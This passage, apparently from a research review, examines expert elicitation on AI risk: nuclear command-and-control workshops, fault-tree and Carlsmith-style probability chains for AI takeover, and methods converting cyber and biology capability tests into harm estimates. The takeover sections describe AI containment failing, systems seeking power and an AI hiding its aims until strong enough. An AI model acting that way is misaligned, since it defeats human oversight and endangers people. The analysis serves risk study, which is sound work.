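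North Korea was the usual example of a state that might adopt AI recklessly, but no North Koreans took part. At the Beijing workshop, participants considered the country's machine learning projects too immature to pose a threat in the foreseeable future, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank.

### Workshops since 2025

Newer workshops have paid more attention to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The largest brought more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and civil society representatives to Washington in April 2025 for a day of scenarios set within the next five years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). They discussed warning, advice to decision-makers, and "adaptive targeting", or changing targets as a conflict develops. The speakers included Robert Kehler,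 a retired general who once commanded American nuclear forces, and Yoshua Bengio (Institute for Security and Technology, *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields*). The institute has since set up an executive committee and four working groups (*AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, 2025), so the same specialists can work on a problem for longer than a day.

In September 2025 SIPRI brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm, including people from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, to work through three escalation scenarios. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) ran its workshops with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Before the workshop it reported on in March 2026, it sent participants two background papers. Such papers save time, but participants also learn from them what the organisers consider important.

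### Pathways without probabilities

One SIPRI participant's scenario is typical of what a workshop produces. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown object underwater. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, the United States notices and does the same, and neither knows that the object is a drone that an American ally has lost control of. A planner can use the scenario to see where a phone call could stop the escalation and to decide who should be able to call whom. The scenario doesn't indicate how likely any of the steps is. Some workshops ask participants for numerical estimates, but these did not.

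Readers also depend heavily on the organisers' accounts of what the experts thought. Both reports often state that participants "seemed to agree", without counting them. The Beijing workshop allows a partial check, because the Russian council published its own account. It reports a consensus that nuclear powers would soon use machine learning to modernise their strategic weapons. Boulanin and colleagues, who drew on all four workshops, expected adoption to be slow and the latest advances to take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. The Russian account also describes real restrictions on military AI as no longer feasible, while SIPRI's recommends negotiating them.

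Workshop organizers can limit this problem. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, about a meeting of 20 specialists in July 2026, warns readers not to treat it as a consensus statement. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), describes workshops on preventing accidental nuclear use that ended in agreed summaries. Agreement makes a summary more trustworthy, but as with Delphi texts, it may remove the most interesting disputes.

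Organisers also decide which kinds of AI to leave out. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because it would either save or destroy humanity and so make nuclear strategy trivial. SIPRI's report covers only AI built for narrow tasks, on the grounds that even the most optimistic researchers considered AGI science fiction for the foreseeable future. Müller and Bostrom's poll had already shown that this claim about researchers was wrong when SIPRI published it. Leaving out AGI looks more serious now that general-purpose models are the leading form of AI.

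Secrecy is harder to fix. Governments publish little about AI in their nuclear forces, and people who know the details can't reveal them to foreign participants. A participant who says that a country would never rely on a single warning system may be describing real procedures, repeating official policy or guessing.

But secrecy is also the best argument for workshops. A serving officer is unlikely to write down the probability that their own country's warning system will fail, but may explain over two days, without being named, what would worry a commander. Discussion also combines knowledge that no single specialist has. Without the AI specialist in San Francisco, RAND might have concluded that AI could simply find the missiles.

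Experts can still give numerical estimates when the subject is secret. RAND's first Delphi study, on atomic bombing, produced estimates that stayed out of public view for years. A government could run a similar study today with people who have access to classified information, although outsiders would have no way to check the result.

### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, as many workshop participants had recommended. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) cites a 2022 statement by France, Britain and the United States, another from a 2024 summit on military AI, and one by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden later that year.

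The best-documented origin of the American pledge is a government commission. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire recalls that the National Security Commission on AI recommended restrictions in 2021. He then suggested that the United States rule out AI for decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Pentagon staff found strange. The commission may have known of RAND's and SIPRI's reports, which were already public, but that alone would not show that the reports influenced it.

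SIPRI working groups in Beijing proposed a declaration on human control in September 2018, almost four years before the three Western powers made theirs. But participants noted that nuclear-armed states already seemed to agree that handing the launch decision to AI would be morally wrong, so the Western declaration could easily have originated independently.

The evidence for other links is little more than timing. Non-government experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council discussed AI in nuclear command in December 2023 and again in June 2024, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). Xi and Biden made their statement that November. The Chinese and American experts may have briefed their governments, but the timing doesn't prove it. Pugwash met in Rome three days before an assembly of Nobel laureates and others adopted a declaration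 there on 16 July 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* traces that text to the declaration the laureates made in Chicago in 2025.

The pledges also leave open most of the pathways the experts identified. McGuire argues that the United States should use AI throughout its command system, including early warning, and reserve only the decision to launch for the president. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states support human control without agreeing on what it means. On a narrow reading, a president who ordered a launch because an AI had wrongly reported an attack would have kept the pledge.

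## Expert probabilities in causal models of AI catastrophe

Participants in the nuclear workshops described how a crisis might escalate but didn't estimate how likely each step was. Builders of causal models divide an AI catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. Hardly anyone has good grounds for choosing between 2% and 20% as the chance that humans lose control of AI, but some people know a lot about a single step, such as whether testing would expose a dangerous system before its release. When two experts reach different overall probabilities, they can also trace the difference to the steps where they disagree.

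One common form of causal model is the fault tree, a diagram with a failure at the top and, below it, the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose a hospital has mains power and a generator, each with an independent 10% chance of failing in a storm. The chance that the lights go out is 1% if both have to fail (an AND gate) and 19% if either failure is enough (an OR gate). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, contrasts fault trees with event trees, which start from one event, such as a blackout at a nuclear plant, and branch forward through what could happen next.

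Each step in a causal chain needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that others have happened. The chance that fire will destroy a particular house this year is tiny, but it is much higher if the kitchen is already burning.

Small differences in the probability of each step compound over a long chain. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps and an expert gives each a 70% chance. The overall probability is 0.7^6, or 11.8%. An expert who gives each step 80% gets 26.2%, and one who gives each step 60% gets 4.7%. These last two experts differ by only 20 points at each step, but one overall estimate is more than five times the other.

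### Six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds humans and then seizes control. Baum had earlier helped to run the AGI-09 poll. An AND gate joins six conditions:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- someone builds a "seed" AI that can start the process
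- containment fails
- humans fail to give the AI safe goals
- the AI doesn't adopt safe goals by itself
- nothing deters it from causing harm

The lower levels divide these further. For example, humans might fail to give the AI safe goals because they never tried, had a flawed theory, made a coding error or were sabotaged. The diagram also shows where measures such as review boards for risky research could reduce the danger.

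At two points, Barrett and Baum did not know which logic gate to use in their fault tree. Safe goals might require precautions both before and during the AI's self-improvement, or either precaution might be enough. If each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals would be 51% if both were needed and 9% if either was enough. An expert could therefore estimate both failure probabilities correctly, and the tree could still give a result that was far off because it used the wrong gate.

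Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities. A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigned probabilities to three of the six conditions, based on the writings of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI might hide its real aims until it is strong enough to act on them, while Goertzel expects it to reveal them before it learns to lie well.

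| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | Combined result: 25% |

Neither man supplied these numbers, although Goertzel commented on a draft. Baum and colleagues inferred them and chose the weights according to which arguments they found more convincing. They also set the other three conditions to 100%, although they doubted that a seed AI is certain to be built. If the chance of someone building one were 10%, the combined result would fall from 25% to 2.5%. They say they made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They left formal surveys of experts, covering all six conditions and the more detailed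 events below them, for future research.

The order of averaging also affects the result. With equal weights, averaging the two men's figures at each step and then multiplying the averages gives 26%, while averaging their totals gives 31%.

Baum and colleagues applied the tree to confinement, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. Bostrom favours strong confinement because it makes escape harder, but Goertzel argues that an AI in contact with people is less likely to develop in an undesired direction. In the combined estimates, containment fails with a probability of 51%, and humans fail to give the AI safe goals with a probability of 55%. If confinement lowered the first figure to 41% but raised the second above 68%, it would increase the total risk. The tree shows that researchers would have to compare these two effects to decide how strong confinement should be, but Baum and colleagues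 did not estimate them.

### Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

The best-known chain of steps comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, as part of a project to examine the organisation's worldview, though *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* presents the conclusions as his own. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Such systems might seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

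Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, collected the estimates of reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had approached, and later additions brought the published reviews to twelve. In 2023 he added 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The table gives each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, with 2070 as the deadline:

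| Step | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 70% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
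| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 50% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's potential | 95% | 85% | Under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 3% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The reviewers' medians and ranges for single steps exclude answers that did not follow Carlsmith's structure. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, merged several steps and gave the highest overall probability. The reviewer who gave under 0.1% for the last step may have misread it. The next lowest answer for that step was 50%.

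Carlsmith put the third step at only 40% because he expected tests to expose many faults before release. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than losing control of the world. He considered his figures unstable. His low and high estimates for the steps gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%.

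The reviewers' highest total is almost four million times their lowest. Most of that gap comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% for the third step and 0.5% for the fifth. Thorstad's total would rise from 0.00002% to 0.7% with Carlsmith's figures for those two steps. The reasons for their disagreement are therefore mostly in what they wrote about those steps.

The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated the risk at about 2%, for different reasons. Wallace gave a 10% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070, but thought they would be fairly dangerous if they were. The engineer gave 90% for the first step but 10% for the fourth, expecting people to learn from earlier, smaller failures. The AI agents of late 2026 arguably meet Carlsmith's definition. If they do, the first step is settled, and Wallace's other answers give a risk of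 about 17%, while the engineer's give under 3%. If the second step is also settled, since companies compete to sell such agents, Carlsmith's original figures for the remaining four steps give about 10%.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They seem to have expected dangerous systems but also an effective response. The last step is partly a value judgment about how bad a future without human control would be, and a good forecasting record is little help with that. The same group separately put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 40%, half their figure for the first step, so they must have thought Carlsmith's systems were easier to build than AGI.

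This was only partly a structured elicitation. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, who gave their estimates after reading a long argument by one of its employees. Most signed their reviews, and there was no second round. The comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* still exposed one misunderstanding about what counts as planning. Ben Garfinkel counted a system as planning only if more time to think would improve its decisions, while Carlsmith had a looser definition in mind. A Delphi organiser would have tried to settle the definition before asking for estimates.

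### A map of disputed questions

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project aimed to map the whole dispute about AI risk rather than a single argument. Its first product was a diagram linking contested questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether safety research will succeed, so that changing the answer to one would affect the others. The organisers planned to have experts supply the probabilities. But the quantitative model the project published in August 2023, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, was built on Carlsmith's chain and took its expert figures from his reviewers. Users can adjust the probability of any step with sliders and see the new overall probability.

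The article gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%, about three times the median of their own totals. The software probably took the median answer at each step and multiplied those medians. Doing this with the published reviews gives about 9%. The result need not match any reviewer's view. For example, Thorstad's tiny figures reduce his own total almost to nothing but barely affect the medians of single steps.

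The model represents disagreement between experts by fitting a curve to their answers for each step. Its output suggests that about 10% of experts would put the total above 17%, but three of the twelve reviewers did: Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The model may omit Soares, since it returns no value for some reviewers who did not accept the six steps. The fit may also lose the link between one reviewer's answers at different steps. Kokotajlo was above the median at every step and Lifland at five of the six, but a model that treats the steps separately will often combine one person's high answer with another's low one.

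The model also lets users give weight to general considerations outside Carlsmith's argument, such as the analogy between AI displacing humans and humans displacing other species. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a group that discussed the model recommended giving these considerations the same weight as the six steps. That weight did not come from an elicitation, although it can change the result as much as any of the expert estimates.

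The team hoped that a shared model would help opponents agree, and cited a dispute over old oil platforms off California in which 20 of 22 organisations accepted the same plan after using such a model. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because nobody can yet observe the later steps of an AI takeover the way marine biologists can count the fish around a platform.

### Which catastrophe, if there is one

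Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) examined how much of the danger researchers attribute to such systems. It asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among six explanations. In August 2020, the survey invited 135 people at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

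The five named scenarios were:

- one hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over
- many AIs that seek influence and later turn on humans
- AIs that pursue easily measured targets until humans lose some of their influence over the future
- a war between humans that AI makes possible or worse
- deliberate misuse outside such a war

Each named scenario received a median probability of between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" received 20%, but individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

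The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, which resemble Carlsmith's, a combined 50%. So even a perfect estimate from his chain might cover only about half of the existential risk from AI that these researchers envisaged. But the scenarios overlap, and Clarke and colleagues say they would change many things about the survey if they ran it again.

The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports further results from an unpublished version of the paper. The median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People in government and policy work were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were somewhat more worried about AI that optimises for the wrong thing. As with Saeri's panel, respondents' fields may have influenced which dangers they thought likely.

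### How a chain can mislead

Critics of Carlsmith's method mostly argue that its estimates are too low. Some call the error the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so the combined probability shrinks as steps are added, whatever the subject. *Power seeking AI and existential risk* illustrates this with a simulation that picks six probabilities at random between 10% and 90% and multiplies them. Most results are below 5%, and the average is under 2%, so the method can produce a low estimate of risk even when the answers reflect no opinion about AI.

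Some evidence suggests that the format had this effect on the reviewers. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, and would have expected a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the steps multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate, partly because of this objection.

Carlsmith accepts that the bias is possible, but replies that some events do require many things to happen, which a short argument can hide. He also rewrote his argument in three steps and again got about 5%. That is weak evidence, because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent.

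A chain also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of its steps, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares wanted to ask instead how many things must go right for humanity to survive. If survival needed six successes, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival would be 26% and the chance of catastrophe 74%. The same reluctance to give high probabilities would then raise the estimate of catastrophe. The group that discussed the 2023 model agreed that Carlsmith's version leans towards optimism, but did not think a pessimistic structure was the solution.

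Experts may also give too little weight to the earlier steps that each estimate assumes have happened. To estimate the fifth step, they have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, and consider what that implies about its governments and companies. Suppose there is an even chance that these are careless, so that each of six steps has a 90% chance, or careful, so that each has a 50% chance. An expert who can't tell which should put the first step at 70%. If the expert then writes 70% for every step, the probability of all six is 11.8%. The correct answer is the average of the probabilities for the two cases, 53.1% and 1.6%, or about 27%. Each step that happens makes it more likely that governments and companies are careless, so the expert should put the sixth step at 88%.

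Correlation can also make the next step less likely, since a damaging failure might frighten governments into recalls, new laws and international agreements. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could well be enough to avert catastrophe, while Soares expects people to respond badly even to clear warnings. An organiser could ask experts for the overall probability directly as well as step by step, then ask them to explain any gap. The superforecasters' questionnaire included a question of this kind.

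### What people have used the models for

Others often use Carlsmith's six steps as a framework for their own work. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave its own estimates for them, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its evidence around claims closely related to his premises. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, uses his argument as an example to convert into a formal network of probabilities because he had already stated the probabilities and how the steps depend on each other.

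Some later models use fewer steps. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein start from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity could survive. Progress might stall, governments might ban the research, the AIs might have harmless goals, or humans might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each had a 50% chance of saving humanity given that the others had failed, the risk would be about 6%, but if each had a 20% chance, it would be about 41%. Four steps are easier to keep in mind than six, but the risk estimate is still very sensitive to each probability.

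Others doubt that experts should have to give a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use other ways of expressing uncertainty. This would fit Carlsmith's main purpose in giving numbers, which was to make disagreement productive.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that policymakers would have difficulty using analyses of AI catastrophe directly to rank safety measures or set limits on risk. For example, a regulator considering compulsory testing before release would need to know how much it lowers the probabilities of the third and fourth steps in Carlsmith's chain, but Carlsmith and his reviewers estimated the probabilities without specifying any such policy. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons cover narrower events, and experimenters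 can test some of their steps.

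## Turning AI test results into estimates of harm

AI companies test whether their models could help with dangerous work such as hacking before releasing them. The tests measure what a model can do, but the damage also depends on how many criminals use it, how well their victims defend themselves and how much each successful attack costs. The companies' safety frameworks mostly consider only capability. When a model passes a certain level, the company adds safeguards, but it doesn't measure how large the risk was or how much the safeguards reduced it.

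Aviation regulators set limits directly on risk. In the United States, a fault that would stop an aircraft from flying on safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, want to make similar limits possible for AI. Their December 2025 method converts the difficulty of the test tasks a model can solve into an estimate of yearly damage. They use "uplift" to mean the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected damage, that comes from using AI.

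### Actors, attempts, success and damage

The method calculates risk by multiplying four numbers: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised these numbers to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8% and $1.2 million, the expected damage would more than triple, to about $346 million a year, even though none of the four numbers had doubled.

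The work has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the four numbers, and the chance of success into the stages of the attack.
3. Estimate every number for attackers who get no useful help from AI, mainly from past incidents.
4. Choose tests whose tasks resemble the attackers' work.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve harder and harder test tasks.
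6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly damage.

The choice of scenarios already leaves a lot out. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations, and the team favoured those that have been common in the past. The scenarios could therefore miss attacks that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues think such attacks will be a small part of the total over the next 12 months.

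An outside specialist reviews each baseline number in step three. The team once tested a reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. His objections showed that he was reading carefully, but a reviewer can only catch numbers that conflict with what he already believes.

Step five takes the most time. Experts see about five tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one that the attackers' model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then use the IDEA protocol to estimate the number the scenario needs, giving a range and a best guess. If a scenario has ten numbers to estimate and five tasks for each, every expert gives 50 of these answers, then does a second round after the discussion. One scenario can take an expert up to a month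 of part-time work.

### Combining the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation

The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn numbers. In each run, the computer picks one expert and draws a value for each of the four numbers from that expert's range, most often near the expert's best guess. It then multiplies the four values and records the result. If 10% of the results are above $1 billion, the estimated chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion is 10%.

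Drawing all the values in a run from one expert keeps that person's opinions together. The 2023 model built on Carlsmith's six steps may not have kept each expert's opinions together.

The average of the runs can be well above the figure that the best guesses alone would give. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from one attack is $1 million, with absolute limits of $0.2 million and $10 million. SaferAI's formula for quantities adds the lower limit, four times the best guess and the upper limit, then divides by six, which gives a mean of about $2.4 million. Most of that comes from the upper limit, which is probably the figure the expert knows least about.

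Murray and colleagues also simplified how some of the numbers depend on each other. More criminals would presumably attempt a type of attack that succeeds more often, but the simulation doesn't link the number of attackers to the success rate. The ranges describe uncertainty about an average attack rather than how much attacks vary, so the method probably underestimates risks where a few rare disasters cause most of the damage.

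### A two-hour pilot with five usable panellists

SaferAI had tested the main idea in a pilot published in March 2025. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a large company. The experts estimated the probability that the group succeeds in making and deploying malware (harmful software) once it has completed the earlier stages. The researchers told them that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

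The test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles taken from competitions. Each puzzle comes with the fastest human team's solving time as a measure of difficulty. The organisers chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. Participants had seven and a half minutes to read about each puzzle and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

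Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and seven answered every question. The organisers then excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. In the published answers, only five people's estimates remain from the third puzzle onwards, three in one discussion group and two in the other.

The experts estimated that the AI models of the time would raise the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mostly because the two groups disagreed. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team about four hours, the three people in Group A gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while both people in Group B gave 33%.

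Group A argued that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while developing real malware involves many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both groups had the same information about the puzzles, so better scores would not have settled the argument. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommended experiments that compare people's performance on a realistic task with and without AI.

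The session also had more ordinary faults. Participants asked how strong the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had, and some made different assumptions when they answered. A few felt pushed to raise their estimates because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. More time and a fuller description of the scenario would have reduced these problems, but probably not the disagreement between the groups.

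### Cybench in 2026

When the pilot took place, a model that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical. In Anthropic's tests, which used 35 of the 40 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 later solved 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model also solved all of them. *CT0* (2026) reports lower scores from a different set-up, in which the best system solved 28 of 33 puzzles within three attempts, but it also finds that whole-puzzle scores no longer separate the strongest models.

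By the pilot's estimates, a criminal group with unrestricted access to one of these models would now have a 40% to 65% chance of success at the malware stage. That is well above 25%, but it depends on five people's guesses about a model none of them had seen. Even a model far better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.6 would get the same estimate, because the test has no harder puzzles.

SaferAI's rules call for tests on which the best models still score well below the maximum, so Cybench no longer qualifies. Anthropic now reports results on newer cyber tests, but estimating harm from those results would require new answers from experts. An elicitation that takes months can easily go out of date before it is finished.

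### Nine cyberattack scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the full method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they worked through only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate experts. The model answered the questions five times, each time in the role of a different security specialist, and one human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

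In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. An AI that could solve every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a harder test based on real software flaws, would raise expected damage much further. None of the four numbers was consistently the main cause of the change across scenarios, and attempts per attacker never was. In these risk models, AI therefore makes attacks both more common and more successful.

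The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the mean even if the best guess rises. In the example of the $1 million attack, raising the best guess to $1.1 million but narrowing the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million would cut the mean from about $2.4 million to about $1.2 million. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how a language model expresses uncertainty.

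The scenario that both panels worked on allows a direct comparison:

| | Human panel | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine cybersecurity experts | One language model in five roles |
| Rounds | Two, with a discussion in between | One |
| Chances of success | Reference for comparison | Within 6% of the human figures on average, never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | Wide disagreement, growing with AI capability | Often lower, by up to 70% |
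| Increase in total expected damage | Much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten | Smaller |
| Uncertainty as AI improves | Grows | No clear pattern |

The close match on probabilities is partly to be expected, since all the panellists had the baseline in front of them and a probability can't go above 100%. The number of criminals who might take up ransomware has no such limit. If the human experts are nearer the truth, the results for the other scenarios are probably too low, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

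The simulated panel sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, which makes no sense because the more capable model can do everything the weaker one can. Human participants made similar mistakes. Two people in the earlier pilot lowered their estimates when they moved to a harder puzzle, and one of the nine experts in the ransomware study gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

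Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at present. They publish the numbers so that critics can point to the specific estimates they dispute. Real losses offer another check. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses stay flat, the model needs correcting. But the records are poor, because victims often hide attacks and hardly anyone counts failed attempts.

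### Pandemic risk with and without safeguards

For biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, took a shorter route from test to harm. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. It then repeated the question under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. These conditional questions spare an expert on viruses from having to predict progress in AI. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, included these:

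| Assumption | Probability of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. If an epidemic would kill exactly 100,000 people, a 1.25% probability means 1,250 expected deaths. The safeguards would cut the probability to 0.4% and the expected deaths to 400. Developers still publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download, so the 0.4% assumes stricter rules than exist today.

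In the middle two rows of the table, the experts assigned a slightly lower risk to AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus than to AI passing a written test, even though the first is much closer to causing an epidemic. The difference is small and could be noise. They may also have taken the test result as a sign of rapid progress in AI generally, in which case the 1.5% includes dangers that have little to do with the test.

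Most panellists expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on this test, the Virology Capabilities Test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If the experts on the panel stood by their answers, their estimate for 2028 should have risen to 1.5%.

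The institute's next survey suggests that forecasters did not draw that conclusion. After August 2025, it asked 77 people, including 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology, about a slightly broader event that also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median estimate of 0.3% for 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The two panels were different, and some people in the later one may not have known about o3's score. People asked about a hypothetical test result may also imagine it changing the world more than the real result does.

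### From the virology test to the laboratory

A laboratory experiment made it possible to score those 77 forecasters' predictions. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and measured how many completed three basic laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 novices with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

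The forecasters had expected much more from AI:

| Group | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists know the most about laboratory work, but their estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so they may have ranked last partly by chance. Still, the result is a reason not to treat specialists' estimates as the standard of accuracy.

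Only nine people completed the tasks, so the experiment can't rule out a real effect. The 95% interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large effect when novices worked at a computer. On the virology test that o3 had passed, novices with AI scored about 28% and those without it 5%. A model can therefore greatly improve people's test scores while making no measurable difference in the lab, which is similar to what Group B had argued about hacking puzzles.

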